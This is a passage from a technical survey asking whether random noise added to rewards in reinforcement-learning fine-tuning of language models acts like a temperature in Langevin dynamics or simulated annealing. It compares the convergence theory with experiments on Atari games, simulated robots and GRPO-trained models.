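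Their main assumptions, restated for a reward, are that the gradient changes smoothly and that far from the origin it pulls the parameters back with a force that grows with distance. The gradient estimate must also be right on average, with a limited mean squared error. For $d$ parameters, the number of steps is then of order

$$\frac{d + 1/T}{T\,\lambda_*\,\varepsilon^4}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon$ controls the accuracy. The spectral gap $\lambda_*$ measures how fast the process forgets where it started, and it hides the difficulty. In the general bound that Raginsky and colleagues give, $1/\lambda_*$ can grow exponentially in $d + 1/T$. They point out that special structure might remove the exponential dependence on $d$, and they describe a smoothed objective for which it disappears. The exponential dependence on $1/T$ is unavoidable when there are several separate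 optima, for the reason Kramers' formula gives.

Raising the temperature would shorten the run but lower the final reward. Near a smooth peak, each direction in which the reward curves downward reduces the average reward by $T/2$ in the stationary distribution. With 1,000 such directions, keeping the total loss to 0.1 requires a temperature of 0.0002, and the exponential factor for a barrier of 0.1 is then $e^{500}$. Language models have billions of parameters, although the reward may be almost flat in most directions, and those directions add little to the loss. Starting at a high temperature and then cooling partly avoids this tradeoff, but the cooling must still be slow enough for the run to leave the last deep trap.

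In the theorem, the added Gaussian noise lets the algorithm escape poor local optima. Error in the gradient estimate only weakens the guarantee, through a term that vanishes as the estimate becomes exact. Raginsky and colleagues therefore suggest averaging each gradient over at least $1/\eta$ samples, where $\eta$ is the step size. A step size of $10^{-6}$ would mean at least a million samples per gradient.

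Zhang, Liang and Charikar (2017), in *A Hitting Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, proved a much shorter time bound by requiring only that the process come near some member of a target set once, instead of reaching its stationary distribution. If the target is the set of approximate local optima, the bound is polynomial in the number of parameters. They assume a bounded parameter region, a smooth objective and gradient estimates that are rarely extreme. Their version of the algorithm returns the best point visited, which requires evaluating the objective accurately.

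The local-optimum result also extends to smoother approximations of the objective. For any sufficiently smooth function that differs from the true objective by no more than about $T$ anywhere, the process will find an approximate local optimum of that function in polynomial time. In effect, noise at temperature $T$ smooths out bumps of about height $T$ but leaves deeper traps. This is the best theoretical support for the hope that modest noise helps quickly, and it applies to a rough landscape with shallow traps.

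One application is training a linear classifier on examples whose labels are randomly flipped. The flip rate may vary between examples and may reach one half at the boundary between the classes. SGLD on a smoothed objective finds a nearly optimal classifier in polynomial time. The label errors make training harder, and the separate noise that SGLD adds to the parameters helps overcome this.

Zhang and colleagues also explain why the same guarantee doesn't hold for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Gradient error moves the parameters by an amount of order $\eta$ per step, whereas Langevin noise moves them by order $\sqrt{\eta}$. At a step size of $10^{-6}$, Langevin noise moves them a thousand times farther if the other constants are equal.

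Later work has tightened these bounds, but the basic obstacle remains. *Global Convergence of Langevin Dynamics Based Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization* (2017) reduced the number of gradient evaluations for SGLD to order $d^7/(\lambda^5\varepsilon^5)$, where $\lambda$ is again a spectral gap that can be exponentially small. Chen, Du and Tong (2019), in *On Stationary-Point Hitting Time and Ergodicity of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, tightened the bounds on hitting times and showed that, under suitable conditions, the time to reach a point with almost no gradient need not depend on $d$, though such a point may be a poor optimum or a saddle.

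Exponential bounds persist in recent papers. In *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2025), whose method favours broad optima over sharp ones, the sufficient number of steps still grows exponentially with $d$ and $1/T$. *Langevin for Nonconvex Optimization* (Naldi, Rando and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantees to biased gradient estimates and to zeroth-order methods, which estimate a gradient from values of the objective alone, but its bounds depend on a constant that may also be exponential in $d$ and $1/T$. *Zeroth-Order Langevin Dynamics for Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) achieves constants that are at most polynomial in $d$, but its guarantee on the final value is for an objective with an added curvature term, and the temperature must still be low. For annealed dynamics, *Global Convergence of Third-Order Langevin Dynamics for Non-Convex Optimization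 via Simulated Annealing* (2026) keeps the logarithmic cooling, with a critical constant that depends on the landscape as in Hajek's theorem.

### Saddle points are much easier

Noise frees gradient ascent from a saddle point far faster than from a local optimum. At a saddle point, the gradient is zero but the reward still rises in some direction, just as a hiker on a mountain pass can go up without first going down. Without noise, gradient ascent stops if it lands exactly on a saddle point and moves very slowly near one.

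If the reward curves upward at rate $\lambda$ along the way out, a small distance $x$ from the saddle grows as $e^{\lambda t}$ and reaches unit distance after a time of about $\ln(1/x)/\lambda$. Starting a million times closer to the saddle adds only about $14/\lambda$, so a tiny push is enough. Without one, the delays can accumulate. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) constructed fairly natural cases in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* where plain gradient descent takes exponential time, while a version with occasional random pushes takes polynomial time.

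*How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) analyzes an algorithm that follows the gradient and adds a small random displacement only when the gradient is nearly zero, then waits a set number of steps before it may add another. The starting points from which gradient descent would get stuck form a thin band around the saddle, and a random displacement is very unlikely to land in it. The algorithm takes on the order of $\log^4(d)/\varepsilon^2$ steps to reach an approximate local optimum, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\varepsilon$ is the size of gradient that counts as nearly zero. For a billion parameters, $\log^4(d)$ is about 180,000. An earlier bound by Ge and colleagues grows at least as fast as $d^4$, which is $10^{36}$ for the same number of parameters.

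The result requires smooth first and second derivatives, and every saddle must be strict, meaning that the reward curves clearly upward in at least one direction. A plateau caused by nearly uniform rewards does not meet the second condition, because the curvature there is also tiny, and a random push moves the policy to a point that is almost as flat.

Jin and colleagues' algorithm stops at local optima, and the small displacements that move it off a saddle point would not carry it over a high barrier. If a stalled run recovers soon after someone adds a little noise, it was more likely stuck at a saddle point or behind a low barrier than behind a high one.

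### Annealing an entropy bonus

Reinforcement learning theory has its own form of annealing, which needs no random motion. The designer adds an entropy bonus, or a KL penalty towards a broad reference distribution $\mu$, and reduces its strength over time. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength. Researchers often call $\tau$ a temperature as well, but it changes the objective that training climbs, whereas the Langevin temperature shakes the parameters while they climb an unchanged one.

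*Entropy annealing for policy mirror descent in continuous time and space* (Sethi, Šiška and Zhang, 2024) analyses control problems in which a system moves partly at random until it leaves a given region, assuming exact gradients and continuous updates. With $\tau$ fixed, the policy converges exponentially fast to the optimum of the modified objective. A smaller $\tau$ brings that optimum closer to the true one but slows convergence.

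Sethi and colleagues found schedules that balance the two errors. With a discrete set of actions, setting $\tau = 1/(s+1)$ at time $s$ brings the policy's value within order $1/S$ of the true optimum by time $S$. For general sets of actions, under further conditions, $\tau = 1/\sqrt{s+1}$ gives an error of order $1/\sqrt{S}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Under the first schedule, $\tau$ reaches 0.01 at time 99, while the logarithmic schedule with $c = 0.2$ needs 490 million steps to reach the same value. The units of time are not comparable, but as the target value shrinks, the time needed grows polynomially under the first schedule and exponentially under the logarithmic one.

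Annealing can be this quick because the problem has no barriers to cross. Sethi and colleagues let the policy adjust its preference for each action in each state separately, so their objective, though not concave, has none of the poor local optima that shared parameters can create. Mei and colleagues (2020) had already proved exponential convergence for softmax policies with a fixed entropy term. The version of their theorem in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) requires the best action's probability to stay above some positive level throughout. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) extends this kind of result to some policies built from features. Such guarantees are therefore sometimes possible with shared parameters, but none of these results covers a large language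 model.

Removing the entropy term can also leave it unclear which of several equally good policies training will converge to. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this by using a lower temperature to estimate each action's value and a higher one to choose among actions. If the lower temperature goes to zero faster, the policy converges to the reference policy restricted to optimal actions. This policy can still produce several good answers, which matters for language models that tend to lose all but one of their methods.

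### What the theorems require of the noise

The guarantees for annealing and Langevin dynamics apply to noise that a designer adds under tight control. Whether errors in a reward can play the same part depends on how closely they match four conditions:

- The noise must have a known strength. Escape times depend exponentially on $h/T$, so an error of a factor of two in the temperature can turn 22,000 steps into 490 million. Choosing the right strength also requires some idea of the barrier's height.
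- The noise must be fresh at every step and zero on average. A push that keeps recurring in the same direction acts as an extra slope, and the process then climbs a different objective.
- The strength must not depend on position. If it does, the process gathers where the noise is weak. In one dimension, with a perfectly flat reward and a temperature $T(\theta)$ that varies from place to place, the stationary density of the Langevin equation is proportional to $1/T(\theta)$, so the process spends twice as long where the noise is half as strong. Oberweis and Cayci (2025), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime*, did prove fast convergence with noise that varies with position. Their result covers networks so wide that the parameters barely move during training, which removes the barriers as well.
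- The noise must fade slowly. To end at a global optimum with near certainty, the temperature has to fall no faster than Hajek's logarithmic schedule allows. At a constant temperature the process never settles, and the designer must instead pick out the best policy it passes through, which takes an accurate measure of reward.

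## Does reward noise act like a temperature?

Fresh reward noise, like Langevin noise, is random at every step and zero on average. Langevin noise is added directly to the parameters with equal strength in every direction, whereas reward noise multiplies the gradient of a sampled response's log-probability. The strength of reward noise therefore depends on what the policy samples and how certain the policy already is.

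### What the noise does to one update

Suppose an update uses $n$ independently sampled responses, and fresh noise $\varepsilon_i$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ goes into each reward. Write $s_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ for the direction that makes response $i$ more likely, and $b$ for a fixed baseline. The gradient estimate is then

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (r_i - b)\,s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \varepsilon_i\, s_i$$

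The second sum is the noise's whole contribution. Its mean is zero, so the average update stays the same. The errors on different responses are independent, so the cross terms in the covariance vanish and leave

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[s\,s^\top\big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,F(\theta)$$

The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information, which measures how much the policy's probabilities change when the parameters move in each direction. Wei and colleagues prove the single-response version, in which the noise adds a total variance of $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2$. This equals $\sigma^2$ times the sum of $F$'s diagonal entries. They argue that the extra variance keeps the policy moving where the gradient has nearly vanished and helps it get past sharply curved regions.

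Sampling responses already makes the gradient noisy, usually much more than reward noise does. If the model solves a problem half the time and the baseline is 0.5, then $r_i - b$ is always +0.5 or −0.5. Its square is 0.25, so sampling alone contributes a covariance of nearly $0.25F/n$. The noise in Wei and colleagues' main experiments has a standard deviation of about 0.029 and a variance of about 0.0008, which adds only 0.3% to that. But on very hard problems, where the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the reward's own variance is about 0.001, so the added noise roughly doubles the total.

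### How hot is it?

A Langevin step of size $\eta$ moves the parameters with variance $2\eta T$ in every direction. A plain gradient step of the same size turns the reward noise into movement with covariance $\eta^2\sigma^2F/n$. Along a direction where the Fisher information equals $f$, the two match if

$$T = \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2 f}{2n}$$

Where $f$ is near 1, the implied temperature is $\eta\sigma^2/(2n)$. Larger steps and noisier rewards raise it, and more responses per update lower it.

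The same comparison is common in research on supervised training, where the noise comes from computing each gradient on a small batch of examples. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) and *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) both describe an effective temperature proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues, 2017) tested this scaling on image classifiers. Multiplying the learning rate and batch size by the same factor left the learning curves nearly unchanged. A higher ratio led to flatter minima and often to better results on new images.

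Similar learning curves do not establish a Gibbs distribution, however. To derive one, Jastrzębski and colleagues had to assume that the noise is constant and equally strong in all directions, that something keeps the parameters from drifting off to infinity, and that training runs for an exponentially long time. They consider these assumptions too restrictive for practical training. With these assumptions, their equation for the dynamics implies a temperature of $\eta\sigma^2/(2S)$ for batch size $S$, the same form as above, although the distribution they give has a different constant. In *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, Luo and Wang (2020) found in numerical tests that some of that paper's relationships may not hold beyond its special case.

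A typical fine-tuning run shows how small the implied temperature is. In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter model with 128 responses per update and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. If the updates were plain gradient steps, $f$ were 1, and the added noise had a standard deviation of 1, as large as the reward itself, the temperature would be $10^{-6}/256$, or about $4 \times 10^{-9}$. That is about a million times lower than 0.005, a temperature at which a barrier of 0.1 is already practically impassable. With noise of the size that Wei and colleagues used, the temperature would be about $3 \times 10^{-12}$.

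Two of those assumptions might make the estimate too low:

- The Fisher information could be much larger than 1, because $s$ adds up contributions from every token in a response. If each of 2,048 tokens contributed 1, the temperature would rise to $8 \times 10^{-6}$, which is still hundreds of times too cold. Averaging the loss over tokens, as Wang and colleagues did, cancels even this gain.
- Plain gradient ascent would probably need a far larger learning rate. With $\eta = 0.1$ the temperature is about 0.0004, and the exponential factor in the escape time for a barrier of 0.1 is $e^{256}$.

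Most fine-tuning uses Adam rather than plain gradient steps. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Once noise dominates the gradient, doubling the noise also doubles the divisor, so the random steps stay the same size and the average step towards higher reward halves. The implied temperature is then roughly half the learning rate times the typical size of a parameter's gradient, so it would differ between parameters. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a typical gradient size of 1, it would be $5 \times 10^{-7}$.

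GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation has a similar effect. In any group whose rewards differ, the squared advantages average exactly 1, with or without added noise. Noise therefore cannot make the advantages larger overall, and it takes the place of signal instead. In a large group with success rate $p$, the average gap between the advantages of correct and wrong responses is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)+\sigma^2}}$$

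At $p = 0.5$, this gap is 2 without noise, 1.41 with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.89 with $\sigma = 1$. For randomly flipped rewards, Rad and colleagues derive a corresponding gap equal to the surviving share of the signal divided by the standard deviation of the noisy reward. Uniform groups are the exception because noise is the only difference between their rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation scales that noise up to full size.

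### Why the noise fades as the policy becomes certain

Reward noise is weakest once the policy has settled on an answer. Take a prompt with two possible responses, and let a single logit set the probability $p$ of the first. The score $s$ is $1-p$ when the model samples the first response and $-p$ when it samples the second, so the Fisher information is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The implied temperature is therefore $\eta\sigma^2 p(1-p)/(2n)$. At $p = 0.999$ it is about 250 times lower than at even odds.

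A similar limit holds for any number of responses that each have their own logit. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, studied bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of actions and receives a random reward. They proved that the expected squared length of the gradient estimate is at most

$$4R^2\,(1-\pi_{\max})$$

where $R$ bounds the size of the observed rewards, noise included, and $\pi_{\max}$ is the probability of the likeliest action. The bound goes to zero as any one action takes over, whether that action is the best or the worst.

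In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO, the random part of training has the form of a Wright–Fisher diffusion. This equation comes from population genetics, where it describes how a gene variant's share of a population fluctuates by chance. For a vector $\mathbf p$ of response probabilities and groups of size $G$, it reads

$$d\mathbf p = (\text{average effect of the reward})\,dt + \frac{\eta\sqrt{\nu}}{\sqrt{G}}\;\Sigma(\mathbf p)^{1/2}\,dW_t, \qquad \Sigma(\mathbf p) = \operatorname{diag}(\mathbf p) - \mathbf p\,\mathbf p^\top$$

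where $\nu$ sets the speed of the random motion. The fluctuations come from sampling a limited number of responses, so they occur even with a perfect verifier. The matrix $\Sigma$ is what makes them shrink near certainty, with or without reward noise.

The square root in this equation fits natural-gradient steps, which multiply the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix so that equal steps change the policy by comparable amounts. Plain gradient steps on the logits give $\Sigma^{3/2}$ instead, because converting a change in logits into a change in probabilities multiplies it by $\Sigma$. With two responses, the random movement in $p$ compares with its size at even odds as follows:

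| Probability of the likelier response | Natural-gradient steps | Plain gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 20% | 0.8% |
| 0.999 | 6% | 0.03% |

The arithmetic model that answers in one line shows why this matters for a barrier. Suppose it writes out its steps with probability 0.01 and, when it does, answers correctly with probability 0.4. The Fisher information for the log-odds of writing steps is $0.01 \times 0.99$, about 0.01. For the log-odds of answering correctly after writing them, it is $0.01 \times 0.4 \times 0.6$, or 0.0024, because noise can affect that skill only when the model uses it. If the model wrote out its steps half the time, these values would be 0.25 and 0.12. The variance of the noise is therefore 25 to 50 times smaller for a model that almost always answers in one line than for one that already tries both methods.

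Fading noise does have an advantage in problems without barriers. Mei and colleagues proved that their bandit learner ends up choosing the best action with probability one, with a small constant step size and no cooling schedule. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to any constant step size. The noise fades quickly enough not to disrupt learning, but no action's probability falls so fast that the learner stops trying it. The problem has no barriers because each action has its own logit, so exact gradients would also reach the best action.

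In Mei and colleagues' simulations, the search was still slow with fading noise. They used ten actions with average rewards between 0 and 1, and added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each observed reward. The learner started with a 2% or 3% chance of choosing the best action and eventually settled on it, but only after long plateaus. They also proved that in some problems the plateau's length is at least proportional to $1/\pi_0$, where $\pi_0$ is the best action's initial probability. Reward noise does not remove this dependence on the starting policy.

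### Does it meet the Langevin conditions?

Deliberately added reward noise satisfies the requirement to be fresh and zero on average. It fails the others in ordinary fine-tuning:

- Its strength is hard to know. The designer sets $\sigma$, but the temperature also depends on the Fisher matrix, which differs between directions and changes throughout training.
- Its strength depends on position. Noise vanishes along directions that leave the policy unchanged, and it is weak along those that affect only rare responses. Since a Langevin process lingers where its noise is weak, a nearly deterministic policy can stay that way for longer.
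- It fades on the wrong schedule. The temperature falls as the policy becomes certain, and a strong reward can make that happen long before the policy has explored the alternatives.

Reward noise acts more like a true temperature with natural-gradient steps. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with different rewards, reward noise is the only randomness, and the steps are very small. The long-run density over $p$ is then proportional to $e^{R(p)/T}$, where $R(p)$ is the expected reward and $T = \eta\sigma^2/(2n)$. This is a Gibbs distribution at exactly the implied temperature. When the rewards are nearly equal, however, reaching it takes on the order of $n/(\eta^2\sigma^2)$ steps, which is about 1.3 million for 128 responses, $\sigma = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$. The example has no barrier, so it is not evidence that the noise could cross one.

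### What happens to policy entropy?

If reward noise worked like the sampling temperature, it would always spread the policy's probability more widely. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, proved that it can do the opposite. They considered a policy whose rewards are coin flips: every response earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, regardless of quality. For one unclipped natural-gradient step of size $\eta$, the expected change in entropy is

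$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(\pi_{\text{new}}) - H(\pi_{\text{old}})\big] = -\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{2G}\;\Phi(\pi_{\text{old}})\,\eta^2 + O(\eta^4)$$

where $G$ is the group size. For a policy over $K$ possible responses,

$$\Phi(\pi) = K - 1 + K\,H(\pi) + \sum_{a=1}^{K}\log\pi(a)$$

The paper's main text omits the 2 from the constant's denominator, but the proof in the appendix supports the version here. No term of order $\eta$ appears, because a coin-flip reward is as likely to raise a response's probability as to lower it. An earlier formula for entropy change, which keeps only the first-order term, therefore predicts no change.

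With two responses, of which the likelier has probability $p$, the formula becomes

$$\Phi = 1 + (1-2p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

$\Phi$ is 1 at even odds, so entropy falls on average, but $\Phi$ is about −0.76 at $p = 0.9$, so entropy rises. $\Phi$ changes sign at about $p = 0.824$.

The shape of the entropy curve explains the reversal. Entropy is a bell-shaped function of the logit, with its peak at even odds and long tails on both sides. Noise moves the logit up or down with equal probability. Near the peak, both moves reduce entropy. Moving the logit by 0.5 either way from even odds lowers the entropy from 0.693 to 0.663. In the tails, a move towards the peak raises entropy by more than an equal move away lowers it. Starting from $p = 0.95$, where the entropy is 0.199, the same two moves give 0.279 and 0.138, which raises the average to 0.208.

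Raising the sampling temperature never causes such a reversal, because it flattens any distribution that is not already uniform. The effect of Langevin noise on the logit does reverse at $p = 0.824$, because the sign of the average entropy change depends only on the curvature of the entropy curve at that point. The theorem therefore distinguishes reward noise from a sampling temperature but not from a Langevin temperature. It also describes only one step. A policy at $p = 0.95$ gains entropy on average from the first step, but some runs will still drift towards certainty.

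The threshold of 0.824 applies only when there are exactly two responses. Suppose two responses each have probability 0.495, and 98 others share the remaining 1%. The two main responses are equally likely, yet $\Phi$ is about −724, so sufficiently small steps raise entropy. This happens because the rare responses gain probability on average. A lucky reward multiplies a rare response's probability and an unlucky one divides it by a similar factor, but doubling 0.0001 adds more than halving it removes.

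Chen and colleagues checked the sign of $\Phi$ in a real model by sampling 64 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each of 500 mathematics problems. Their estimate was negative for 358 problems, which fits the rising entropy in their unclipped training runs. The theorem is less useful for predicting how much entropy will change, because its $\eta$ is the size of a step in the policy's log-probabilities, while an optimiser's learning rate applies to parameters that many responses share.

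Other features of training can easily mask this effect, because they change entropy in proportion to $\eta$ instead of $\eta^2$. A real reward does this whenever correct responses are more or less likely than wrong ones. Wang and colleagues identify another cause, which is sampling only from the model's most likely tokens while the update treats the samples as coming from the full policy. Adding the same positive constant to every advantage then lowers entropy, and adding a negative one raises it. In their experiments, excluding over-long responses from the update lowered entropy, while counting them as failures raised it. With exact sampling, the runs were indistinguishable. A change in entropy after adding reward noise is therefore weak evidence of a temperature-like effect unless sampling and every other setting stay the same.

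### When reward noise really is a temperature

One kind of reward noise reproduces a softmax temperature exactly. Draw an independent number $g_a$ from the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, for every possible response $a$. Then choose the response with the largest noisy reward, $r_a + T g_a$. The probability of choosing response $a$ is

$$\frac{e^{r_a/T}}{\sum_{c} e^{r_c/T}}$$

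This identity is called the Gumbel-max trick, and its proof treats the choice as a race that the shortest waiting time wins. If $g$ has a standard Gumbel distribution, then $e^{-g}$ is an exponential waiting time with rate 1. The response with the largest $r_a/T + g_a$ also has the smallest $e^{-r_a/T}e^{-g_a}$, which is an exponential waiting time with rate $e^{r_a/T}$. When several independent exponential waiting times start together, the probability that a given one ends first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates.

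*A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) notes that scaling the Gumbel noise has the same effect as changing the softmax temperature. The result is the Gibbs distribution used in simulated annealing.

The identity requires each response to keep one noise value throughout the comparison and the learner to choose the response with the highest noisy reward. In fine-tuning, GRPO instead redraws the noise each time it scores a response and then takes a small step. Over 1,000 steps, a constant push from the reward adds up to 1,000 times its one-step size, but independent noise typically adds up to only about 32 times its one-step size, so any particular draw matters less as training continues.

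Independent noise for every response also scales badly to language, where mediocre responses vastly outnumber good ones, so at least one mediocre response almost always draws a very high noise value. Sharing noise among responses of the same kind would avoid much of this problem.

Bandit methods make better use of noise by giving more of it to actions they have tried less. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (2017) analyses a learner that picks the action, or arm, with the highest sum of average observed reward and Gumbel noise. If every arm gets noise of the same size, the learner ignores how uncertain each average is. Mei and colleagues describe a two-armed example from this paper in which the temperature at round $t$ stays below $1/(2\log t)$. The learner's regret, the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best arm, then grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

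Scaling the noise separately for each arm, according to how often the learner has tried it, fixes this. For $K$ arms and $N$ rounds, the regret is then at most of order

$$\frac{K\log^2 N}{\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average reward between the best arm and any other. A second bound, of order $\sqrt{KN}\,\log K$, does not depend on the gap.

Perturbed-history exploration achieves a similar effect by adding noise to past rewards. Before each choice, it mixes random made-up rewards into every arm's record, recomputes the averages and picks the arm with the highest average. The made-up rewards nearly average out for an arm with a long record, but they can raise the average of an arm tried only a few times. Randomised least-squares value iteration extends this to sequences of decisions. It adds noise to the stored rewards, fits a new estimate of each action's long-run value,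 and follows that estimate for a whole episode before drawing new noise. Under suitable assumptions, both methods have proven regret bounds that grow more slowly than the number of rounds or episodes.

In these methods, the noise stays fixed while the learner fits its estimates to it and acts on them. The learner may therefore pursue an overestimated action long enough to discover its actual value, and the new evidence corrects later estimates. Reward noise in GRPO, by contrast, changes before the policy can respond to it and has little effect on responses the policy has hardly tried.

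A close equivalent for a language model would give each kind of response its own random bonus, train until the policy had adapted to those bonuses, and then replace them. Each bonus would be a persistent error until it was replaced, and the method would work only if the policy learned it. If the bonuses were never replaced and no true rewards corrected the result, the policy would keep favoring whichever kind of response got the largest bonus.

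## Does adding noise to the reward on purpose improve training?

Researchers who add noise to rewards on purpose have mostly reported better training. Their experiments cover video games, simulated robots and language models, and the kind of noise varies considerably. In fine-tuning, however, the noise is far too weak to push a policy out of a local optimum the way heat pushes a particle over an energy barrier, so the improvement needs another explanation.

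### Random bonuses in video games

Many exploration methods give a learner a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. In *Perturbation-based exploration methods in deep reinforcement learning*, Aenugu (2020) asked whether such methods work because they reward novelty or just because they disturb the reward. Aenugu tested bonuses unrelated to novelty. At each step of an Atari game, the program had a 50% chance of adding a random amount between 0 and 0.1 to the reward.

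PPO with these bonuses beat the standard PPO scores in 23 of 47 games, averaged over five runs per game. With a second algorithm, the bonuses helped in 16 of 33 games. Scores rose a great deal in some games, but if the bonuses had no overall effect, they would still appear to help in about half the games by chance. The bonuses were also never negative, so learners collected more of them in longer games. Some learners may have improved because the extra reward encouraged them to stay alive, and a constant bonus would do that just as well. Aenugu didn't compare random bonuses with novelty bonuses, so the original question stayed open.

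### Noisy rewards for simulated robots

Ma and colleagues' Random Reward Perturbation comes closer to annealing. It adds zero-mean Gaussian noise to every reward and steadily reduces the noise to zero. By default, the standard deviation starts at 1 and reaches zero 30% of the way through training.

They tested it on nine simulated robot tasks, such as making a humanoid stand up or turning an egg in a robotic hand. Each task came in two versions. The dense reward measured progress, for example how much closer a block was to its target, while the sparse reward was 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Ma and colleagues added the noise to PPO and to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from a large store of past experience. They averaged the learning curves over five runs and then tested the final models 100 times. The table gives the average scores for some of the tasks:

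| Task and reward | SAC | SAC with noise | PPO | PPO with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a block in the hand, sparse | 0.30 | 68.33 | 0.00 | 60.32 |
| Turn a block in the hand, dense | 55.96 | 80.03 | 64.58 | 81.97 |
| Push a block to a target, sparse | 0.00 | 75.64 | 0.00 | 40.33 |
| Push a block to a target, dense | 13.40 | 18.11 | 12.39 | 17.37 |
| Slide a block to a target, sparse | 0.00 | 15.32 | 0.11 | 17.76 |

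Noise raised the final score in all 36 comparisons of task, reward and algorithm. The printed margins of error don't help judge these gains because most are exactly 0.00 and a few in the tests of noise settings are infinite. Still, a jump from 0.30 to 68.33 is too large to attribute to chance, and similar jumps occurred in most of the sparse tasks.

The sparse tasks are mostly plateaus, where noise at least keeps the learner moving. Of the three methods that reward novelty, only ExploRS was clearly better than noise on these tasks. It beat SAC with noise in eight of the nine, while Random Network Distillation scored lower than SAC with noise in six. But the novelty methods often needed fewer steps. Ma and colleagues recommend noise mainly because it is simple and adds almost no computation.

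They also describe the method as robust to the strength of the noise. That holds for most tasks, but in the sparse sliding task, PPO scored 5.0 with a starting noise variance of 0.5, 17.8 with 1 and 9.7 with 1.5. In the dense version of the egg task, SAC scored slightly lower with the weakest noise than with none.

### Fresh noise for PPO, stored noise for SAC

PPO and SAC receive different kinds of noise. For PPO, the program draws a new noise value at each step, trains on the latest batch of noisy rewards for ten passes, and then discards the batch. For SAC, it draws one noise value for each experience and stores the two together. The same error therefore recurs whenever SAC reuses that experience, though it is scaled down as training goes on.

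The SAC noise is therefore a persistent error. SAC's value network, which predicts future rewards, can learn part of this error, and the robot then seeks out situations whose value the network overestimates. Some methods for bandits and value estimation similarly hold noise fixed while the learner acts on it. GRPO has neither a value network nor a store of old experience, so the SAC results are weak evidence about language models.

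The printed algorithm for SAC also contains a puzzling formula. At step $t$ of a run of $T$ steps, it replaces a stored draw $\varepsilon$ with

$$\max\Big\{0,\; \varepsilon - \varepsilon\,\frac{t}{\lambda T}\Big\}$$

where $\lambda$ is the fraction of training in which noise should be present. Early in the run, this sets every negative draw to zero and keeps the positive ones, so the noise becomes a bonus that averages about 0.4 per step at the default strength. After step $\lambda T$, when the noise should be gone, the negative draws come back as positive bonuses that grow until the end of training.

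None of this matches the zero-mean, fading noise that Ma and colleagues describe, so it's probably a misprint. The PPO algorithm applies the limit of zero to the noise's standard deviation, which keeps the average at zero. PPO still improved about as much as SAC, so an accidental bonus is unlikely to explain the gains.

Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that noise widens exploration. They first show that a training step on noisy targets makes a network's outputs vary more from one input to another. They then treat this as more varied behaviour, which doesn't follow, because a policy can choose very differently across situations and still choose the same action every time in any one of them. In one of their cases, where a softmax turns estimated values into action probabilities, larger gaps between the values make the choice more predictable.

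### A barrier in MountainCar

One of the experiments does have a true local optimum. In MountainCar, a car sits in a valley and must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to reach the peak on the right. Reaching the peak earns a reward of 1, and each push subtracts an amount proportional to its force. Doing nothing is a local optimum because it gives a reward of 0, while pushing a little lowers the reward without getting the car to the peak.

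Plain SAC and NoisyNet, which adds noise to the network's parameters, both learned to apply no force. SAC with reward noise found the peak and then learned the best policy. Two of the three novelty methods also found the peak quickly, while the third was still widening its search when the run ended.

Reward noise therefore kept SAC out of a poor local optimum. This is a weaker result than an escape, because the noise was there from the start and the learner never settled at the poor optimum. The noise was also the stored kind, and the task lets the car try many small variations of its behaviour.

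Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method struggles when rewards are extremely sparse or tasks are extremely long, because noise does not direct exploration. Hard mathematics problems have both features for a language model, which must make hundreds or thousands of good token choices before it receives a single reward.

### Noisy rewards for language models

Wei and colleagues ran the main test on language models. They trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters using LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. They used GRPO with four sampled responses per problem. The noise was either uniform, between −5% and +5% of the maximum reward, or Gaussian with the same standard deviation, about 2.9% of the maximum.

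The tests were GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and Geometry3K (geometry problems with diagrams). After 9,000 steps, accuracy was as follows, with the better of the two kinds of noise in the last column:

| Model and test | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 84.91% | 89.07% | 90.76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 39% | 48.01% | 52.55% |
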